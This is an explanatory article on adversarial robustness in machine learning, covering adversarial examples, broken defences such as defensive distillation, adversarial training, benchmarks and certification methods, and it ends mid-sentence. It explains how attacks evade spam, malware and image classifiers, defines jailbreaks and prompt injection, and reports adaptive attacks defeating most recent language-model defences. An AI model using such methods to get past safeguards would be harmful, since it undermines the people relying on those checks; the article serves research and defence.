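# Adversarial robustness: why gains on narrow problems have not carried over to general AI systems

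## What adversarial robustness is and how it is measured

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to behave correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. It is a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. Researchers began with spam filters around 2004 and moved on to image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models. They have made measurable gains on tightly specified problems. Gains are weaker on general-purpose models, which accept any text and attempt almost any task, and specialists disagree about whether these gains amount to progress at all.

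An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or composed so that a model fails on it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known one, a photograph of a panda whose pixel values were shifted by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. A person cannot see the difference. GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, recognised the panda in the original but labelled the altered version a gibbon with high confidence.

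*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes an older example that uses text. To try to get past a junk mail filter, a spammer can misspell the words that give a message away and add words that are common in legitimate mail. Readers can easily see the odd spelling, unlike the changes to the panda's pixels, but this doesn't matter to the spammer as long as the advertisement stays readable.

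Definitions of an adversarial example differ on whether the change to the input must be small. Many authors require it to be. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, defines an adversarial example as a small, well-crafted change to a natural input. Biggio and Roli call this requirement a misconception, because a real attacker will use all the freedom available and aim for the most confident error. Their view fits text much better, since a reader can notice almost any change to a sentence.

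### From spam filters to deep networks

In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get spam past a linear classifier, a program that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Words with the largest weights affect the total most, so an attacker would change those first. Biggio and Roli date the start of the field to this work.

For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist attacks better than linear ones. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a nonlinear classifier to detect malicious PDF files and then attacked it. With their most aggressive strategy, only 0.025% of the malicious files evaded detection. They attributed this to the classifier's nonlinearity, but their attack was suited to linear classifiers, and nobody had yet tried an attack designed for nonlinear ones.

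*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes an attack that uses the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the classifier's score fastest. The attack changes a malicious file slightly in the direction that makes it look more legitimate, computes the gradient again, and repeats. Formally, it searches for the input x that minimises the "maliciousness" score g(x) while keeping x within a distance d_max of the original file. The attack could only add keywords to a PDF, because removing content tends to corrupt the file. Even so, 5 to 10 additions were enough for almost every malicious file to evade a linear classifier, and the attack also worked against nonlinear classifiers, though less easily. An attacker without access to the target could train a copy on 100 files labelled by the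 target and do nearly as well. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

Deep-learning researchers found the same weakness while studying a different question. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what image networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost imperceptible. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled every picture an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues named such images "adversarial examples" and found that many of them also fooled other networks, including some with a different design or different training data. This property, called transferability, makes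 an attack developed on a copy of a model useful against the original.

### The four parts of a robustness problem

Testing a claim of robustness requires defining the task, what counts as a failure, what the attacker may change, and how to score the result. In the PDF experiment, the task was to separate malicious files from legitimate ones, and a failure was a malicious file that passed as legitimate. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but could not remove any. The score was the share of malicious files that got through, with the detector set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of legitimate files. For a typical image classifier, the task is to name the object, and a failure is a wrong name. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, and the score is accuracy on the altered images.

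In security research, a threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. The limit on the size of a change, such as 8/255, is called the perturbation budget. It is a proxy for the condition that a person would still see the same object, which nobody can write down exactly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, describe success within such a budget as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. For example, a classifier that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot.

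Testing at a single budget can also be misleading. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy across a range of budgets, because a classifier that is more accurate on unaltered data may lose accuracy faster under attack.

A robustness problem is narrow when researchers can state all four parts so exactly that a program can check whether an attack succeeded. It is general when the system takes open-ended input and serves many tasks, so someone has to judge whether an output counts as a failure. The distinction is a matter of degree. A spam filter reads free text but is near the narrow end because it has one task and two possible answers. Rando and colleagues argue that language models make all four parts harder to specify.

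The failures themselves also differ:

- Misclassification is a wrong label, such as "gibbon" for a panda.
- A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse.
- Prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, from prompt injections, in which the user is usually the victim. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to applications that combine a developer's instructions and untrusted text in one prompt. Current language models enforce no security boundary between the two.

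### Average case and worst case

Machine-learning tests usually report average performance, the share of ordinary inputs that a model gets right. Worst-case robustness is performance against the best attack that the threat model allows, and it can be far lower than the average. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes about one-sixteenth as large, chosen to make the network fail, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

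Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why adversarial changes affect a model's output more than random noise does. The model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have an average absolute value of m, an attacker can shift the total by εmn by raising every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ε. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so its expected effect on the total is zero.

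Repeated attempts widen the gap further. If a defence stops 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 3,000 attempts, the probability is about 95%.

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who sees one attempt fail will change the next, which improves the odds. Sending the same failed input 1,000 times to a system that always gives the same answer achieves nothing. An attacker who finds one input that works can often reuse it or share it, and the original one-in-1,000 rate then no longer applies. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts and some account of what the attacker learned between them.

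### Attackers and ordinary changes in data

Data can also change without an attacker. A model trained on older data gets worse when fog obscures the view, a hospital buys a new scanner, or people pick up new slang. People also call resistance to these changes "robustness", but it is a different property. A developer can collect foggy photographs, measure the model's average error on them, and expect roughly the same error while the weather stays similar. No such sample exists for attackers. Biggio and colleagues point out that classical machine learning assumes a stationary source of data, whereas spammers alter their messages in response to the filter. A filter's score on last month's spam therefore measures its performance on messages written to beat the filter in use at the time, and spammers will write different messages to beat a new one.

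A model that handles random variation better may not resist an attacker any better. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, a digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of attack images. Copies trained with two versions of random noise, up to the same size as the attack, still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on attack images, which is called adversarial training, cut the error rate to 17.9%.

Even that improvement held only against a fast attack that takes a single step along the gradient. Goodfellow and Papernot report in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* that models trained this way were usually still fooled by slower attacks that take many steps.

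### Why a defence must face adaptive attacks

A static attack is one that researchers fix in advance, while an adaptive attack is one they design using knowledge of the defence it has to beat. The history of a defence called defensive distillation shows how much the choice between them can change how robust a defence appears.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They trained one network on labelled images and recorded the probabilities it gave, say 60% for a 7 and 40% for a 1. Then they trained a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities. In both rounds they divided the network's raw scores by a constant T, the "temperature", before converting them into probabilities, and after training they set T back to 1. The success rate of a known attack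 fell from 95% to under 0.5%, which they attributed to a 10^30-fold reduction in the gradients the attack relied on. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped a second known attack, the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) examined why the first attack failed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Training at T = 100 had made the second network's raw scores roughly 100 times larger than usual. With T back at 1, these scores gave probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer usually rounded the gradient to zero. The attack needed that gradient, so it usually failed even though images that would fool the network still existed. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again, made two other small changes, and raised the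 attack's success rate from 0.45% to 96.4%. In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they built three stronger attacks that worked on every image they tried. They also found that raising the temperature did not affect how much an image had to change to fool the network.

Researchers call this effect gradient masking. The defence hides the direction in which to change an input but leaves the errors in place. Goodfellow and Papernot illustrate it with a thought experiment in which a classifier outputs only its top label, without probabilities. A tiny change to the input then usually leaves the output unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow, but the classifier still gets wrong every picture it got wrong before. An attacker can train a substitute model that has a usable gradient, attack that model, and rely on transferability. Biggio and colleagues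 had run into a similar problem in 2013. Neural networks seemed much more robust than the other classifiers they tested, because the score was nearly flat around many malicious files and the attack's search stalled. Steering the search towards known legitimate files let it progress again.

Defensive distillation was not the only defence to fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference, all of them supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on broken or hidden gradients. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model in each original paper. Some of these defences first cleaned up the image with a step that has no gradient. Because the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original, the attacker can run the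 step as normal but compute the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues noted that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to show that none exists. They also listed five warning signs of hidden gradients. One is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Another is that an attack still fails on some inputs even when it can change them without limit. Researchers then began to treat the list as a test to pass, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that a defense can have hidden gradients without showing any of the five signs.

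Defences for language models have the same problem. Nearly a decade after defensive distillation was broken, Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against 12 recent defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

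## Image classifiers and small pixel changes

The field's standard test problem uses CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker may usually change each number by up to 8/255, about 3% of that scale. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") budget because it limits only the largest single change. Robust accuracy is the share of the 10,000 test images that a classifier still labels correctly under the best possible attack within this budget.

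The linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues illustrates how such changes add up. If the score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values and every weight has size 0.01, the worst allowed change shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Changes of the same size in random directions typically shift it by √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, so the worst allowed change has about 55 times the effect.

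### Adversarial training, step by step

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training. Its early form used attacks that took a single step along the gradient, and attacks with many steps still beat it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues trained against many-step attacks and wrote the goal as one problem nested inside another:

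minimise over θ: E [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and f is the network with weights θ. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and E means the average over labelled images. The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing the change δ, with no entry larger than 8/255, that maximizes the loss. The developer solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep this worst loss low.

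Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a procedure called projected gradient descent, or PGD. With the settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, it goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and add a random change within the budget to each.
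2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the 3,072 values.
3. Move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, however large or small its gradient is.
4. If a value is now more than 8/255 from the original, move it back to that limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken ten steps.
6. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, and start again with a new batch.

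Ten steps of 2/255 can move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other, so the attack can recover from a bad random start. The ten-step attack also slows training. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, it makes each round take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They also used a loss that balances attacked images against unaltered ones, because a network trained only on attacked images gets worse at classifying unaltered ones.

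The network learns to resist the attack that the developer ran, which may not be the strongest one possible. It can therefore lower its training loss by making that attack fail while remaining vulnerable to stronger ones, and a test with the same attack would not reveal this.

### A shared attack

Any published figure for robust accuracy is an upper limit, since a better attack could lower it. Until 2020, researchers who proposed a defence usually chose and tuned the attacks used to test it, so a high score could mean a strong defence or a weak attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a common test, AutoAttack.

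They identified two reasons why PGD often failed. One is that its step size is fixed, so the search tends to stall after a few iterations. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

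The other reason was the usual loss function, whose gradient vanishes when raw scores are very large, as they are with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein found the same problem in a later CIFAR-10 defence and wrote a replacement loss. It divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so a developer cannot make the gradient vanish by scaling up the scores.

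AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to tune, runs Auto-PGD once with each loss and adds two existing attacks, FAB and Square Attack. FAB searches for the smallest change that moves an image into another class. Square Attack uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes to square regions of the image. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

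Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

A public leaderboard followed, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) describe in *RobustBench*. It accepts only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no optimisation while classifying an image. Defences that break these rules often just mask their gradients, and each needs a custom attack to test it properly. Every entry is tested on the same images, with the same attack and the same limit on pixel changes. A one-point difference between two entries is therefore informative about the classifiers, which it was not when each team ran its own test.

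A developer can build a defence that the shared attack, AutoAttack, happens to handle badly. RobustBench therefore also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained with a tailored attack, and ranks entries by that figure. Tailored attacks lowered the score of one 2021 defence from 71.28% to 64.20%. They lowered MeanSparse's score from 75.28% to 73.10%, which moved it out of first place.

### From 44% to 74%

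An ordinary network on the RobustBench leaderboard labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0% of attacked ones. The figures below, also from RobustBench, show the main advances over this baseline.

| Year | Main change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training on many-step attacks | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | A loss that balances attacked and unaltered images | 84.92% | 53.08% |
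| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network with extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and better-chosen network sizes | 93.68% | 73.71% |

This is real progress by the standards of a field in which most defences fail under a new attack. Madry and colleagues' method lost some of its reported accuracy over the years but never failed completely, and the defences in every later row build on it. Some defences published at major conferences in 2019 and 2020 now score below 0.3% on the same leaderboard.

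The gains have slowed, though. Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points between 2017 and 2020 and by about 8 in the next four years. The 2024 network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was still first on RobustBench in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists it as first in June. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to that network, is second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks MeanSparse first, but only because it uses the AutoAttack score and leaves out the tailored attack.

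Some later work has reduced the computation needed for training without raising the record for robust accuracy. One-step attacks take much less computation than ten-step ones, but networks trained on them can suffer "catastrophic overfitting", in which they suddenly lose their resistance to many-step attacks while still withstanding the one-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that broke down in about half of its runs, and a safeguard that prevented this in all four runs on CIFAR-10. The resulting small networks reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.46 points above the previous best fast method. On a second set of strong attacks, they came within 0.1 points of a network trained the slow way.

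### The limits of scale

Since more data and larger networks had produced much of the improvement, Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far they could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas that predict a network's loss on attacked images, the main one being:

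loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow, but E does not. Better synthetic images lower both B and E, so the team could also estimate what perfect synthetic images would achieve.

The formula indicated that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on, and that network size and data should grow at about the same rate. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters, compared with the record holder's 267 million, using the same amount of computation. It scored 71.59%, about one percentage point higher. They then used more computation to reach the 73.71% result.

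The team forecasts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing power. Coming close to that would take about 10^30 operations, which the team estimates at roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. Their best network took a little over 10^21 operations. The forecast extends the fitted curve across many orders of magnitude that nobody has tested. It also applies to only one family of networks and one training method, and a better algorithm could change it.

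Their best network still misclassified 2,629 of the attacked images, including those it had got wrong even before the attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, each labelled all 2,629. Assuming people would have got the other 7,371 images right, average human accuracy on the full attacked set was 90.46%, surprisingly close to the predicted ceiling for machines.

People failed on many of these images because the attack had changed what they showed. In one case, people no longer recognised a horse. The team classed 727 images as invalid because fewer than two of the four labellers gave the original label and nobody gave it with high confidence. In 39% of these, most people saw the same wrong object as the network. The rest had become too ambiguous to identify.

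Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The human estimate comes from only three labellers, all on the same research team, and the attacks were designed to fool the network, so it doesn't measure how well people would withstand attacks designed for them. The invalid images also show that changes within the 8/255 limit can alter the object, which the limit is supposed to prevent. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. This problem should therefore grow as networks improve, because attackers have to make more meaningful changes to succeed.

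A large gap remains. With the invalid images excluded, the best network still fails on about one in five of the rest, even though the problem has only ten classes, tiny pictures and a precisely defined attacker.

### Changes outside the budget

Outside the benchmark, an attacker can also put a sticker on an object, blur or rotate the picture, or completely change a few pixels. Adversarial training does not train the network to resist these changes, because it searches for the worst case only among the changes the developer included.

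Training against the standard attack can make a classifier more vulnerable to other attacks. Suppose one weighted sum has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and another has ten weights of size 1 and ignores all other values. Changing every value by 8/255, as the standard attack can, shifts the first sum by up to 0.96 and the second by only 0.31, so the training would favour the second. But if an attacker instead changes a single value from black to white, the first sum moves by only 0.01, while the second can move by 1. A patch attack does the same to a small area of the image, changing each pixel there by any amount.

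*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that trade-offs of this kind are unavoidable in a simple statistical model. The trade-offs occur between the ℓ∞ budget and an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, and between pixel changes and spatial changes such as rotation. Training against every type of attack helps, but Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained this way on real images were less robust to each type than a network trained against that type alone.

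Attacks can also succeed with little total change, which the ℓ1 budget limits. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by the full 8/255 gives a total of about 96. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026), one attack limited to a total of 4 succeeded on 96% of the CIFAR-10 images that an undefended network had classified correctly. Such attacks usually make large changes to a few values. With each change capped at 16/255, the attack spread its changes over more values and still succeeded on 93%. Across 18 combinations of attack, undefended network and data set, attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate under caps of 32/255 or less. The effect of the caps varied much more among adversarially trained networks, so results at one cap are a poor guide to results at another.

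Adversarial training has mixed results on images with blur, fog or other ordinary damage. Croce and colleagues compared an ordinary network with three adversarially trained ones on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of the images correctly, while the other three classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly.

Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of damage. On the leaderboard's general corruption test, an ordinary network scores 73.46%, while one trained against the ℓ∞ attack with extra data scores 82.82%. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin and colleagues, 2019) explains the difference by arguing that adversarial training makes a network depend less on fine detail, which noise and blur destroy, and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog washes out. The best score on the corruption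 test, 92.78%, comes from a method built for that test, so a developer worried about weather has better options than adversarial training.

None of these corruptions involves an attacker who picks the worst version. Kaufmann and colleagues tested that case in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2023), using 18 new attacks that fall outside the usual pixel-distance limits. A model's score on the standard tests was a poor predictor of its performance against the new attacks, and other training methods could protect against them better than standard adversarial training. A developer who cannot list the attacks in advance therefore gets less protection than the leaderboard score suggests, and has no clear way to tell how much less.

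The method has carried over to other image sets, though each requires new training. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size but 100 classes, and the best network on RobustBench reaches 42.66% on it with the same 8/255 budget. Results on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, are harder to compare because researchers halve the budget to 4/255. The best figure Croce and colleagues list is 59.68%, against 0% for an ordinary network. Researchers choose each budget, and nothing shows that 4/255 on a large photograph is as hard to resist as 8/255 on a tiny one. A typical ImageNet input has about 49 times as many values, so the attacker has far more small changes to add together.

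### The cost in accuracy and data

Robust networks make more mistakes than ordinary ones on images that nobody has attacked. Papers usually report the robust network's error rate on these images but seldom include an ordinary network's for comparison. Bunzel made that comparison for 186 robust models. How many more mistakes the robust models make depends heavily on what they are compared with.

| Image set and budget | Average gap to the best ordinary model | Average gap to an ordinary model of the same or a similar design |
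|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

The right-hand column is the fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the left-hand column also includes the advantage of better network designs. Even so, about half the models had no exact match, so Bunzel had to use a related design for them. The most robust models do better than average. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust are 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model, and Bartoldson and colleagues' network is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary network on the leaderboard. This comparison somewhat favors their network, which is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra images.

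*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) examines why robustness needs so much data. In its simplest model, each of two classes is a cloud of points in d dimensions, and the learner has to estimate the clouds' centres. When the noise is moderate, a single labelled example can be enough to classify ordinary points with 99% accuracy. With any learning method, the number of examples needed to withstand a small change in every coordinate grows roughly with √d, which is about 55 when d = 3,072.

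This happens for the same reason as in the weighted sum at the start. A learner with few examples estimates every coordinate of the centre slightly wrong. On an ordinary point, these errors push in random directions and largely cancel out, but an attacker can choose changes that make them all push the same way. More examples shrink each error, and so reduce the total error an attacker can produce.

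In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon and colleagues showed that, in the same model, unlabelled examples can close most of the gap. The learner fits an ordinary classifier to the labelled examples, uses it to label the rest, and trains the robust classifier on everything. Their CIFAR-10 network is the 59.53% entry in the table of records. Synthetic images serve the same purpose. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while all of the leaderboard's ten best entries use at least 20 million synthetic ones or build on a network that did. Extra data has worked much as the theory suggests, although the ceiling that Bartoldson and colleagues found would remain even with an unlimited supply.

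In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras and colleagues argue instead that no amount of data can remove the loss of accuracy that comes with robustness. They imagine a classifier that can use two kinds of features. One feature matches the correct label 95% of the time, and a small change cannot flip it. The others are weak, each only slightly more likely to point towards the right label than the wrong one, but there are so many that their average is right more than 99% of the time. An accurate classifier will use the average, but an attacker who can shift each weak feature by twice its signal makes all of them look exactly like evidence for the other class.

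In this model, a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ can have a robust accuracy of at most δ × p / (1 − p), where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p at 95%, a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs is right on at most 19% of attacked ones. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right on 95% of both. This trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy remains even if the learner has perfect knowledge of the data.

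Researchers dispute whether photographs resemble this model. The argument requires that a change within the budget can make the evidence for one class identical to the evidence for another. *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (Yang and colleagues, 2020) measured the distances between CIFAR-10 images of different classes and found that even the closest pairs were several times the budget apart. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on those images must therefore exist, and Yang and colleagues concluded that current training methods don't produce it. The invalid images complicate this reply a little, because a classifier could meet the formal definition of robustness by keeping the label "horse" on a picture that people no longer see as a horse, which isn't what anyone wanted.

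Ordinary and robust accuracy rose together on the leaderboard from 2019 to 2024, which supports Yang and colleagues. Some developers have also reduced the loss of ordinary accuracy by combining a robust network with an accurate one. The best such pair on RobustBench correctly classifies 95.19% of unaltered images, slightly more than the leaderboard's ordinary network, and 69.71% of attacked ones. But robust classifiers that lose no ordinary accuracy are still rare. Of the 184 robust models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the best on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell short by 0.11 points, and the largest advantage on any image set was 0.40 points.

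## Mathematical guarantees, from images to text

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a model's output on a given input, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certificates therefore give a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas tests with attacks give only an upper limit. A certificate doesn't cover attacks outside the budget, and it proves only that the output stays the same, not that it is correct.

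### Proofs about a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. Early versions looked up their advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, engineers trained 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Developers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations covers every combination of five continuous values.

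Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved statements that cover every combination of inputs in a given range. Two of these statements are that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead. Both held for all 42 networks checked, and the proofs took about 11 hours in total.

Each network has 300 internal units called ReLUs. A ReLU adds up weighted values from the previous layer and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is negative. If someone knew which of the 300 totals were positive, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard software could quickly check whether any allowed input gives the forbidden advice. But the units have 2^300 possible on-off combinations, or about 10^90, so checking them one by one is hopeless. Reluplex avoids most of them:

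1. It searches for a violation, here an encounter with an aircraft ahead in which "clear of conflict" gets the best score.
2. It treats the total going into each unit and the value coming out as separate unknowns, and looks for values that satisfy all the linear equations. At this stage the two may disagree.
3. It repairs the units whose output doesn't match their total, one at a time.
4. If a unit has needed five repairs, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
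5. In each case it works out the range that every value can take. These ranges often fix other units as on or off, and if two of them contradict each other, it drops the case.
6. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violation exists and the statement is proved. If some case yields consistent values, they describe an actual violation.

After Katz and colleagues split on about 10% of the units, the ranges often determined all the others, though this is not guaranteed. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Proving one statement about a distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. Another search found an encounter in which a network's output contradicted the original table, an error that the developers planned to fix by retraining.

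The same solver can prove robustness around a single input, which is the kind of guarantee image researchers want. For five arbitrary encounters, the team tested whether changing each input by up to a set amount could alter the advice. The hardest of these proofs took about four hours, for a network with five inputs. The solver used rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks to keep the errors small, so the proofs were not fully rigorous.

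### How large a network can be

Researchers have compared tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest network in the July 2026 round was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters.

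Parameter counts make this progress look bigger than it is, because difficulty also depends on the network's design and on how many inputs the attacker controls. VGG-16 was used in only 18 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, and some of those let the attacker change only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are much harder to verify. One problem set meant to encourage work on them used two transformer image classifiers. The team that proposed them had cut the number of layers and simplified the design, so neither had more than 76,000 parameters. They classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the attacker's budget was just 1/255.

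The winning tool solved 94% of the main-track problems, producing 1,982 proofs and finding 1,182 violations. Entrants choose problems that fit the time limits, so this rate would not carry over to networks in general. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved almost as many, and its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. A computer-generated proof is reliable only if the program that generates it is, and the organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winner and 94 from the fourth-placed tool.

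The competition also included image classifiers that Kaulen had trained specifically for certification, which the report calls state of the art. The table gives the best result for each budget.

| Image set and budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

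At 8/255, the certified figure is less than half of the 73.71% that the best adversarially trained network scores against actual attacks. Most of this gap comes from the certified network itself. Kaulen's training method favours networks whose outputs are easy to bound, and such networks make many more mistakes, even on unattacked images. Verifier timeouts explain little of the gap, since they affected only 1.34% of the images, so the certified network's true robust accuracy can't be above 36.83%.

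The verifier was a bigger obstacle for a wider network at 2/255, timing out on 14.33% of the images after 1,000 seconds on each. This network's accuracy on unaltered images was 85.37%, higher than that of the narrower one in the table, but its certified accuracy was only 60.28%. The wider network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can currently prove it.

### Randomized smoothing

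A different approach avoids analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier out of an existing one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify every copy with the existing network.
3. Return the label that gets the most votes, or decline to answer if the vote is too close.
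4. Use the vote shares to calculate a distance within which no change to the image can alter the winner.

The fourth step works because changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the winner stays the same for every change smaller than

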